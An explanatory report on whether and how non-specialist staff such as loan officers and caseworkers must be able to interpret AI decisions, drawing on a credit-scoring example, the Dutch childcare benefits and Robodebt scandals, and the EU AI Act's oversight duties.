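# Staff ability to interpret AI decisions as a governance requirement

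## What does it mean for staff to interpret an AI decision?

Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to rank job candidates, hospitals to flag patients who may need attention, and public agencies to check benefit claims. The people who work with the results are usually loan officers, recruiters, nurses and caseworkers. They did not build the system and have no training in machine learning, the technique by which a computer derives its rules from past cases instead of from a programmer's instructions. Some laws and supervisors nonetheless expect these staff to be able to interpret AI decisions, in addition to anything they require of the software. This means staff must understand the system's output, recognise when they should depart from it, and explain the decision to the person it concerns.

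*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank's automated system that rejects a loan application because the applicant's current account balance is too low. She is 32, with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the account. Suppose that a loan officer receives her file before the bank replies. His screen shows a score of 78, the bank's approval threshold of 85, and two reasons: "account balance", with a long bar beside it, and "income", with a short one. She has mentioned savings at another bank. He has to decide whether to follow the score and what to tell her.

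The software firm that developed the scoring system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The bank, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer; a bank that builds its own system has both roles. The applicant is the affected person, and the loan officer is a non-specialist user. When the provider and deployer are separate firms, the provider has much of the knowledge about the model, but the deployer makes the decision. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, cites a British survey of financial firms. Half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties supplied the models.

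### Three abilities

One way to define understanding is by what a person can do. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, adopts such a definition, under which someone understands a thing if and only if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. Both are conceptual proposals rather than findings, but they are useful to an employer or supervisor, who can observe what a person does but not what they understand. The loan officer needs to be able to say what the output means, judge when he should not rely on it, and give reasons for the decision.

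To say what the output means, he has to know what kind of number it is. Suppose that 78 is a probability, meaning the system estimates that 78 in 100 applicants with data like hers would repay in full. If it were a rank, it might mean that she stands above 78 per cent of applicants, which doesn't show how many of them repay. "Refuse" is a category, and Günther and colleagues explain the further step that produces it: the model computes a score, which is then compared with a threshold to give a yes or a no. The threshold of 85 reflects how much risk the bank wants to carry; at 75, the same applicant would get her loan. Even the direction of the scale is a convention. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) took a standard dataset built for predicting the risk of default and showed their participants a score for the likelihood of approval instead, so that a high number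 was good news for the applicant rather than bad.

Judging when not to rely on the output is different, because the reasons often don't appear on the screen. The system has no data on the applicant's savings at the other bank, so "account balance too low" is true of her record but describes her finances poorly. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives a medical parallel. A model uses symptoms such as fever and swollen tonsils to estimate a 5 to 10 per cent probability of bacterial infection, and recommends against antibiotics. An expert physician may still prescribe them because she recognises that this patient is especially susceptible to bacterial infection. To make that decision, she needs to know her patient and roughly what the model takes into account, but not the model's coefficients. Departing from the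 system's output in this way is called an override.

Staff may also have reason to doubt the model itself. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, describe a machine learning model of mortgage default that used data from 6 million UK mortgages. When they plotted the interest rate against predicted default, a simple model gave a straight line and the machine learning model gave scattered dots. Anyone can extend the line to an interest rate of 10 per cent, which is beyond the plotted range, but only explicit tests will show how the machine learning model behaves there. A loan officer cannot run such tests, but he can notice that an applicant is unlike the bank's usual customers and ask whether anyone has run them. He should also know roughly how often the system errs. The small neural network that Xuan and colleagues built for their study was right in 73 per cent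 of cases, though a bank's own system may do much better.

The reasons staff need to give depend on who is asking. A colleague or an auditor wants to know why the officer followed the score or departed from it. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she can do about it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that explanations limited to technical details do not give her knowledge she can act on. Broniatowski makes the same contrast using a rejected rental applicant. A technical account would list the coefficients of an equation and show that the result fell below a cut-off, whereas a useful one would tell him that he has no rental history and needs to build one.

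Even a correct and useful reason can mislead. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant that she would get the loan with $14,000 in her account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and come back at 34. This will work only if the higher income does not count against her and being two years older makes no difference. With an irregular model, either condition can fail, even though the bank's statement was accurate for her circumstances at the time. An officer who passes on the figure should know that it does not guarantee approval if the applicant's other circumstances change.

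A person can have one of these abilities without the others. One loan officer might state precisely what 78 means and still wrongly refuse the applicant because he doesn't think to ask which accounts the balance covers. A more experienced officer might see at once that refusal is a mistake, yet believe that 78 is a score out of 100 for good character. He would be right to override the decision, but his explanation to the auditor would be useless. A third officer might tell the applicant that her balance is too low, repeating the words on the screen, but have no answer when she asks whether $14,000 would be enough next year.

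Some evidence suggests that people can read an explanation correctly and still reason wrongly from it. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. They showed them, among other things, a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered a sample applicant's score of 31. The participants generally identified which factors had counted most and whether each had helped or hurt. But four of the nine wrongly thought the chart also showed whether a factor's value should go up or down. One reasoned that the factors with negative contributions must have low values and so needed to increase, which would be bad advice for a factor such as the number of loans the applicant already has. The interviews show that this gap exists, but nine are too few to show how common it is, and the participants were in the position of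 applicants rather than officers.

Staff who can interpret an AI decision don't always do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it sufficiently. The loan officer may know that the score leaves out savings held elsewhere and still click "refuse" on the fortieth file of the day. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the broader category of human-cognitive biases, which affect how people take in information from an AI system when they make decisions or fill in what is missing. NIST considers these biases omnipresent in decisions about AI, from design to daily use. A course can teach officers what a score means, but it will help less if they already know and don't check.

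### The person and the model

Interpretability and explainability describe a model rather than a person's ability, and official bodies use the two terms in nearly opposite senses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the FSI define interpretability as how far a human can understand the model's inner workings, and explainability as how far someone can explain its output to a human. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a decision (the "how") and "interpretability" for the meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose (the "why"). The FSI paper acknowledges the reversal in a footnote, and NIST is now revising its framework.

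The conflicting definitions can matter when, for example, a bank's contract with its provider requires an "interpretable" model. Under the FSI's definition, a person must be able to follow the model's workings, which excludes deep neural networks. Under NIST's, a plain description of why the system made its recommendation might be enough. The rest of this report uses the FSI's meanings for both words.

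NIST's usage does have the advantage of taking the user into account. Broniatowski, whose report NIST published, defines interpretation as a human's ability to derive meaning from an output to make a decision, and illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation for the light is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic. The driver can act sensibly on the light without knowing what triggered it, though she could not tell the mechanic much about the fault.

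Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning a person can follow the path from input to output. One example is a decision tree, which is a branching set of if-then rules. For models too complex to follow, people use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to the result, and counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change in the inputs that would have changed the result.

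An explanation is local if it concerns a single output and global if it describes how the model behaves in general. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), the study behind the Bank of England blog post, explains the mortgage model post hoc, using its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. It averages thousands of local explanations to get a global picture, in which the age of the mortgage is the most important driver of default risk. But Jung and Bracke point out that the main driver for one particular borrower might be the high price of the house. A loan officer who knew only the global picture would give that borrower the wrong reason.

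A model can have either property without staff being able to interpret its decisions. A decision tree does not help an officer who has never seen it, and a large one helps little even if the officer has. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. An officer can also know that 78 is a repayment probability, and that the system has no data on savings elsewhere, when nobody at the bank can trace how the model arrived at 78. The FSI paper also quotes a definition from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, that does not separate the model's properties from the staff's understanding. It defines explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes. Under that definition, the same model could be explainable in one branch and not in the next, and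 a bank that found a problem would not know whether to change the model or train the staff.

### Who needs what

Several people at the bank, including the loan officer, have to make sense of the system, and their needs differ.

| Role | Has to say | Has to judge | Gives reasons to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline user (the loan officer) | What this score means for this applicant | Whether the file holds facts that the system lacks | The applicant and the reviewer |
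| Reviewer with power to override | What the score and the threshold stand for | Whether the grounds for departing from the score hold up | The officer and the auditor |
| Model validator | How the model behaves across all applicants | Whether it suits its purpose, and for whom it fails | Senior management and the supervisor |
| Senior manager | Which decisions depend on the model, and its main limits | Whether the bank should go on using it | The board and the supervisor |

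The validator is normally a specialist who is independent of the model's developers and works mainly with global explanations. The other three roles can fall to people without training in machine learning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that many model risk guidelines from financial supervisors already call for boards and senior managers to understand the models well enough to challenge them. Under US guidance from 2011, business areas using a model should also be able to question its assumptions when the outputs do not seem to make sense. In the loan case, that duty would fall first on the officer, since he is the one who hears about the savings.

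Senior managers ask broader questions. Jung and Bracke suggest that a bank manager will want to know how a credit risk model works in general and how a new model differs from the simpler one it replaces. A manager or regulator may also ask how the model would perform under conditions that have not yet occurred, which Jung and Bracke consider the hardest question to answer fully.

SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, argues in a policy letter on credit scoring that giving everyone the same explanation leaves consumers with more information than they can use and supervisors without a reliable signal of how the model behaves. Staff have a similar problem. Broniatowski expects people who know their field but not machine learning to find detailed mechanistic accounts confusing, and to prefer a simple description in terms they already use. A loan officer may need to know whether the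 balance on his screen includes the applicant's savings, which he would not find even in an excellent validator's report.

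## Why would an organisation need staff who can do this?

Four arguments support training loan officers, nurses and caseworkers to interpret AI decisions, rather than just testing the system thoroughly and telling staff to follow it. The training costs money, and careful checking uses up some of the time that the system saves.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Every system is sometimes wrong. Staff often have facts about a case that the system lacks. They can use those facts only if they know what the output means and what it leaves out. | Staff who understand outputs will correct some wrong decisions. |
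| Owing reasons | A person who loses money or an opportunity should be able to contest the decision. She can do so only if she knows the grounds. Staff are the people she deals with. | Staff must be able to give her the grounds. |
| Being answerable | Someone must answer for a decision that seriously affects a person. Nobody can properly answer for a decision they do not understand. | Whoever makes the decision must understand it well enough to defend or change it. |
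| Depending on the supplier | The deployer makes the decision, but the provider built the system. A deployer that understands nothing about the outputs cannot check what the provider claims. | The deployer needs people of its own who understand them. |

The argument about errors also depends on staff correcting more decisions than they spoil. Suppose a bank's system gets 10 of every 100 loan decisions wrong. If officers reverse four of those errors but also overturn six good decisions, the bank ends up with 12 wrong decisions. Only experiments can show whether staff reduce errors overall. Staff also need time to look at the file and permission to depart from the score, which a better understanding of the system doesn't give them.

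The argument about reasons holds even when the decision is right. An applicant who learns that her account balance counted against her can mention her savings elsewhere, whether or not they change the result. The most disputable premise is that staff have to be the ones who tell her. A bank could print its reasons in an automatic letter, which might satisfy any legal right she has to them. But she may write back to ask whether her other savings count, and someone at the bank has to know the answer.

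The second premise about answerability is too strong, because courts and employers often hold people responsible for what they ought to have known. This helps the argument, because it means a person who accepts responsibility for a decision also has a duty to learn enough about it. But holding people responsible in this way can also blame the wrong person. A loan officer who cannot change the threshold or see how the model works has little control over the result, and a bank that makes him answerable for it may simply be protecting his managers.

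The argument about dependence on the supplier shows only that the deployer needs some people who understand the system. One good validator might be enough to test the supplier's claims before the bank signs a contract. Frontline staff can add what they learn from applicants, for example that many of the bank's customers keep savings elsewhere. The evidence for this argument is thin. Lighthouse Reports, a news organisation that obtained the model Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients, remarks that some agencies do not necessarily understand the systems they deploy, but this does not show that relying on a supplier caused the harm. Official inquiries into two public failures provide more evidence on the other three arguments, because in both cases a government agency devised the system it used.

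### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. In 2013 the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, describes how the model worked. The tax authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check, which could delay payment.

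The reviewers could see what the applicant had entered, and could phone her or ask for documents, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to records, the model used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018, though the tax authority dated its use to 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use unlawful and discriminatory. Reviewers could not tell when nationality had raised a score, so they could not discount it.

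Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box, meaning its users could not see how it worked. But the tax authority had a list of the indicators. Training the model produced a scorecard that gave the points for each one, and investigators obtained eight of these scorecards. The tax authority could have shown reviewers the relevant scorecard lines without a new explanation method. It was also slow to examine the risks itself. According to the Dutch government, the benefits office adopted an assessment of the model's privacy risks only in March 2021.

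Parents fared worse than the reviewers. Amnesty International reports that civil servants asked them for more evidence of their entitlement, but the tax authority consistently refused to clarify when parents asked what was wrong or missing. The hidden indicators explain only part of this, because reviewers who could not tell parents why the model had selected them could still have told them which documents they needed to provide.

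Parents often had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If the tax authority had labelled them as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. The tax authority was later fined €2.75 million for breaching privacy law, as Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported.

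Better-informed reviewers would probably have prevented only some of this harm. If the model sent them 100 applications a month throughout, they saw about 7,200 between 2014 and 2019, far fewer than the number of parents who came forward. The tax authority had other ways of finding suspects, including a team that investigated childcare organisations for organised fraud. Its rules were also so harsh that a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for it to reclaim everything a family had received, and a reviewer's understanding of the score would not have changed that. Amnesty International therefore does not attribute all the harm to the model. The case strongly supports the argument about reasons, since parents could not answer an accusation that nobody would explain. It is weaker evidence for the argument about errors, because reviewers could check the facts of a claim without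 knowing why the model had selected it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation, called income averaging. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients, going back to 2010–11. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme took the tax office's figure for the whole year and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly claims benefits while he earns nothing. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight he was out of work, and the scheme charges him a debt.

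Staff could see what was wrong with the robodebt scheme. Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, published an account from a former employee of Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, who told the public inquiry that colleagues had recognised averaging as illegal and unfair from the first day. Other public servants told the inquiry that nobody had taken their concerns seriously, the Canberra Times reports. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that in February 2017 one employee wrote directly to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, about "a very dramatic change" in how it calculated debts. The employee feared that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme.

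Staff could not justify the debts. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters did not explain the basis of a debt, so people had great difficulty challenging it. An honest explanation would have shown that averaging alone was no evidence of what someone had earned in the fortnights concerned.

By Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 letters a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) puts the unlawful debts at over A$1.7 billion, a larger sum probably because many people had not yet paid. The Prime Minister of Australia has spoken of more than 500,000 victims. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and decided to reduce to zero every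 debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Anyone with the annual figure and a calculator could reproduce a debt, so the failure was not mainly one of understanding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, concluded that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. Officials had set aside concerns about its legality. Those with the power to stop the scheme continued it until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism, and the people who understood the problem could not stop them.

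The Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Under these, Services Australia, the agency now responsible, would consult frontline staff on new programmes and respond to their feedback, and the government would attach to new proposals any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. People would also have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and a plain account of how they work. These recommendations suggest that an organisation that trains its staff to spot errors also needs a procedure for acting on what they find.

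Robodebt is still some evidence for keeping capable people involved. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. A caseworker with time to ask for payslips could have seen that the waiter earned nothing in the second half of the year, but she would also have needed permission to cancel the debt.

After Robodebt, Public Service Commissioner Gordon de Brouwer found that Campbell had committed 12 breaches, according to The New Daily (2024). One was resuming averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts were potentially inaccurate. De Brouwer did not need to prove that she understood the method, because someone in her position had a duty to find out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) did not publish its report on six people referred to it over Robodebt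 until more than two and a half years after the Royal Commission finished. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

Neither scandal involved a system that had proved highly accurate in careful tests. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that when a medical system has done so, it often doesn't matter whether staff can explain its decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. These treatments are justified by evidence that they help.

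Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have done damage. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, testing is a better basis for trust than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can follow the reasoning, some patients will go undiagnosed.

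His alternative is demanding. Regulators would restrict each system to tasks it has been shown in tests to do accurately, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on varied data and compare it with existing practice, and hospitals would recheck it as their circumstances changed.

London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually send these patients straight to intensive care, which is why fewer of them die. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model that they could correct. London argues that the network may have correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the error would be to use it for a different question, such as who can safely go without that care.

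This is a good defence of the network, but a nurse who reads "low risk" on a screen still has to know which of the two questions the system answers. London's argument is therefore a reason not to require people to follow a model's inner workings, but a much weaker reason not to require them to know what its output means. His own proposal would fail if staff did not know which uses the tests had covered.

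Average accuracy also doesn't show which individual decisions are wrong. A bank may know that its system is right nine times in ten, but the loan officer is the one who hears that a particular applicant has savings elsewhere. Conditions can also change between tests. If the hospital ran short of intensive care beds and started treating asthma patients on ordinary wards, the network's low scores for them would become dangerous. Regular audits should eventually reveal this, but a nurse who knew why the scores were low could raise the alarm the same day.

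A further reply is that some decisions require reasons specific to the person affected. A doctor can justify prescribing lithium by telling her patient that trials show it works. But a benefits office that demands money back from a parent is claiming that she in particular was not entitled to it. Even if most people with similar data had claimed wrongly, that would not prove that she did. Even if the model were right 99 times in 100, a parent it got wrong would need to know the grounds for the decision to show that it was mistaken. The office owes a parent those grounds because it is making a claim against her, so greater average accuracy would not remove the obligation.

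*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this alone gives designers a reason to take interpretability seriously. An accurate system is no help if doctors don't use it, though this reason would weaken if doctors came to trust test results more. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explainability. If that is right, a hospital can accept a less explainable model when a clinician decides whether to act on its output, but the clinician's own abilities then matter more.

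### Which argument supports which ability?

Being able to say what an output means has the broadest support. Staff need it to catch errors, deployers need it to check suppliers' claims, and even London's approach depends on it.

The main reason to want staff who can judge when not to rely on an output is that they can catch errors. Of the reasons for wanting staff with these abilities, this one depends most on evidence of how well staff do this. If they spoil more decisions than they correct, an organisation has good reason to limit their overrides. Being answerable for a decision adds some support, but only for people with the authority to change it.

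An organisation needs staff who can give reasons for an AI decision because the person affected has a claim to contest it. Staff and managers are also answerable to auditors, supervisors and courts, and owe them reasons too. More accurate systems would make fewer wrong decisions, but people would still be entitled to ask for the grounds.

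## What does EU law require of the people who oversee an AI system?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes part of this ability a legal requirement. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used where errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring that could deny someone a loan and software that sorts CVs for recruiters. The loan officer's scoring system would therefore normally be high-risk.

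Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes interpreting the output correctly. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent people to oversee them. Article 4, a separate and much weaker rule, covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not.

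A bank cannot avoid these requirements by leaving the final decision to a loan officer. The Commission takes this position in draft guidelines, reasoning that human involvement does not change what a system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Act exempts some systems that carry out only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this exemption never covers profiling, which includes automatically assessing someone's finances.

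### When do the duties start?

The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

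The EU delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The Commission had proposed to make the start depend on whether the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the duties will therefore begin even if the standards are still missing.

Many existing systems may stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider put a scoring system on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, this covers the type and model of system rather than each copy, so a bank could buy an old design in 2028 and have none of these duties. Banks often retrain scoring models on newer data, which would trigger the duties if authorities treat it as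 a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### What the provider must supply

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs.

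In the loan case, good instructions would explain that 78 is an estimated probability of repayment. They would give the system's error rate and warn that it may be less reliable for applicants unlike those in its training data. They would also make clear that "account balance" means the balance at this bank.

The Act does not require an inherently interpretable model, so a bank could use a neural network if the provider supplied enough information for people to make sense of the scores. Article 13 also does not require every system to come with an explanation tool such as SHAP. Only "where applicable" must the provider describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output and include information for interpreting that output.

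Article 13 requires instructions that *deployers* can understand, and the deployer is the bank, not its staff. A manual might therefore satisfy that wording even if only the bank's model validator, and not the loan officer, could understand it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 narrows this gap because it concerns the individual people who oversee the system. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets these people do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

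| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | In the loan officer's case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the score leaves out savings elsewhere, and notice if scores for similar applicants suddenly fall |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Realise that he may be accepting scores without checking the files |
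| (c) | Correctly interpret the output, using for example the interpretation tools available | Read 78 as a probability, and the bars as contributions to the score rather than advice to the applicant |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve the loan although 78 is below the threshold of 85 |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | Have a way to halt automatic refusals when the scores look wrong |

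Points (a) and (c) cover the ability to say what an output means, while points (a), (b) and (d) support the ability to judge when not to rely on it. The list does not require the officer to give the applicant reasons. Article 86 of the Act and data protection law deal with that subject.

Point (b) requires rather little, because an officer who knows about automation bias can still give in to it. Point (d) requires more than understanding. If the bank's software blocks any loan with a score below 85, the officer cannot override the score, just as Centrelink's staff could not stop Robodebt. Point (e) is fairly simple to apply to a system that produces one score at a time, but harder to apply to AI agents, which take many steps without waiting for a person.

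### What the bank must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer such as the bank must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the loan officer, competence would mean being able to interpret the score and recognise its limits. Authority would mean permission to approve a loan despite a poor score. The Act does not define support, but he would plausibly need time to read the file and someone to ask when a score makes no sense.

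This duty covers only the people the bank chooses as overseers. Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise its own staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. It could name two reviewers at head office as overseers and treat its loan officers as ordinary users. The reviewers would then have to have the necessary competence, while only the weaker Article 4 would cover the loan officers. This might be sensible if the reviewers saw every doubtful case, but a reviewer who sees only the score and the form, and never talks to the applicant, won't know which cases are doubtful.

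The bank has other reasons under Article 26 to listen to its officers. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If many customers keep most of their savings at other banks, an officer could reasonably question whether their balances at this one meet that standard. The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, the bank must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system until the matter is resolved.

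According to the European Commission page, a financial institution meets its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This does not satisfy the separate duty to assign competent overseers, so a bank with good governance procedures could still breach Article 26 by assigning overseers who are not competent.

### Does Article 14 require good design or good results?

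Suppose the provider supplies a clear screen and good instructions, and the bank gives its officers a day's training, but three in ten officers still think a score of 78 is a mark out of 100 for good character. Whether anyone has broken Article 14 depends on how one interprets the article.

One can read Article 14 as a design duty, under which the provider must deliver a system that a suitable person can interpret. The article is among the Act's requirements for the system itself, and it begins with how the provider designs and develops the system. The provider must also comply before it sells the system, when it cannot know how the officers at a particular bank will perform. On this reading, the provider in the example has probably done enough.

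Article 14 can also be read as a performance duty, which requires the people overseeing the system to interpret it correctly in practice. Under the article, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks. Officers who routinely misread the score neither oversee the system effectively nor serve that aim. On this reading, oversight has failed in the example, however good the screen is.

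The design reading fits the wording better, since Article 14(4) is about what the provider must *enable* people to do. But even on this reading, the provider cannot rely on its own opinion of the display. Whether the display enables loan officers to read a score correctly is a factual question, and the obvious way to answer it is to test it with loan officers. Article 9, on risk management, also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer.

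Actual performance matters more under Article 26(2). The competence "necessary" for oversight must be enough to do what Article 14 describes, and an officer who still cannot read the score after training does not have it. If the bank knowingly kept him as an overseer, it would struggle to defend that choice. A single mistake would be much weaker evidence of incompetence, because competent people also misread scores. No court has yet chosen between these readings, since the duties do not apply until 2027.

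### How much competence is enough, and who checks?

The Act sets no pass mark, qualification or minimum hours of training for overseers. A recital says that their competence should include an adequate level of AI literacy, but that standard is also undefined. It is therefore unclear whether a loan officer who can read the score but does not know how often the system errs would be competent enough.

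The European Commission is supposed to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of deployers under Article 26. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among those planned for 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published either by late November 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the final version was still outstanding.

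Nobody outside the provider and the bank has to test whether staff can interpret a credit scoring system's output before they start work. The provider assesses its own system's compliance, and the bank judges the competence of its own overseers. Before using the system, the bank must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, describe in that assessment how it will carry out human oversight, and notify the authority of the results. The description doesn't show that the oversight works, though. An authority, normally the financial supervisor in a bank's case, could investigate later, but the Act doesn't specify a test for it to use.

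The provider's instructions may also be too poor for anyone to interpret the output. If they never explain what 78 means, the provider has probably breached Article 13 and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 26(2) still requires the bank to find overseers with the necessary competence, even though an officer cannot learn from general training whether an unexplained number is a probability or a rank.

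The bank would be sensible to ask the provider and stop relying on the score until it answers, but the Act does not clearly require the bank to stop. Its duty to suspend the system depends on a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a confusing manual might not be enough to show one. The amended Article 25, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, gives more rights to firms that take over the role of provider, for example by selling a high-risk system under their own name. The original provider must tell them about known limitations and failure modes and give them technical access for testing. The amendment gives an ordinary deployer no such right, so a bank would do well to put one in its contract.

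### What remains of the duty outside high-risk uses?

Staff also use AI systems that are not high-risk. A loan officer might use one to summarise long emails from customers, and a summary that left out an applicant's mention of other savings could affect the officer's decision. Article 4 has applied to such tools since 2 February 2025, but Articles 13, 14 and 26 would not normally apply.

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge needed to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, it has instead required them to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. The new text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still take into account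 what their staff already know, the context in which the staff will use the system, and the people it will affect.

According to recital 8, the EU relaxed the rule because stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and because data indicated that it created an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. The recital does not identify the data. It also describes the old duty as a duty to "ensure" AI literacy, but omits that firms had to do so only to their best extent. The concern about small firms is reasonable, but it does not explain why the EU relaxed the rule for large banks as well.

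Legal 500 describes the new duty as one of means rather than result. The old duty was already partly one of means, because a firm that had done its best could fall short without breaching it. The bigger change is that an authority can no longer ask whether staff know enough for their work, only whether the employer took suitable measures to improve their knowledge. A bank could probably comply by running a course on its email tool, even if several officers learned little from it. Its case would be weaker if it gave loan officers and software engineers the same general video, because it must still consider what each group knows and does.

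The Commission's original proposal would have gone further, but Paul, Weiss notes that lawmakers kept a duty on providers and deployers. The firm advises businesses to keep training records and tie training to the systems their staff use. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

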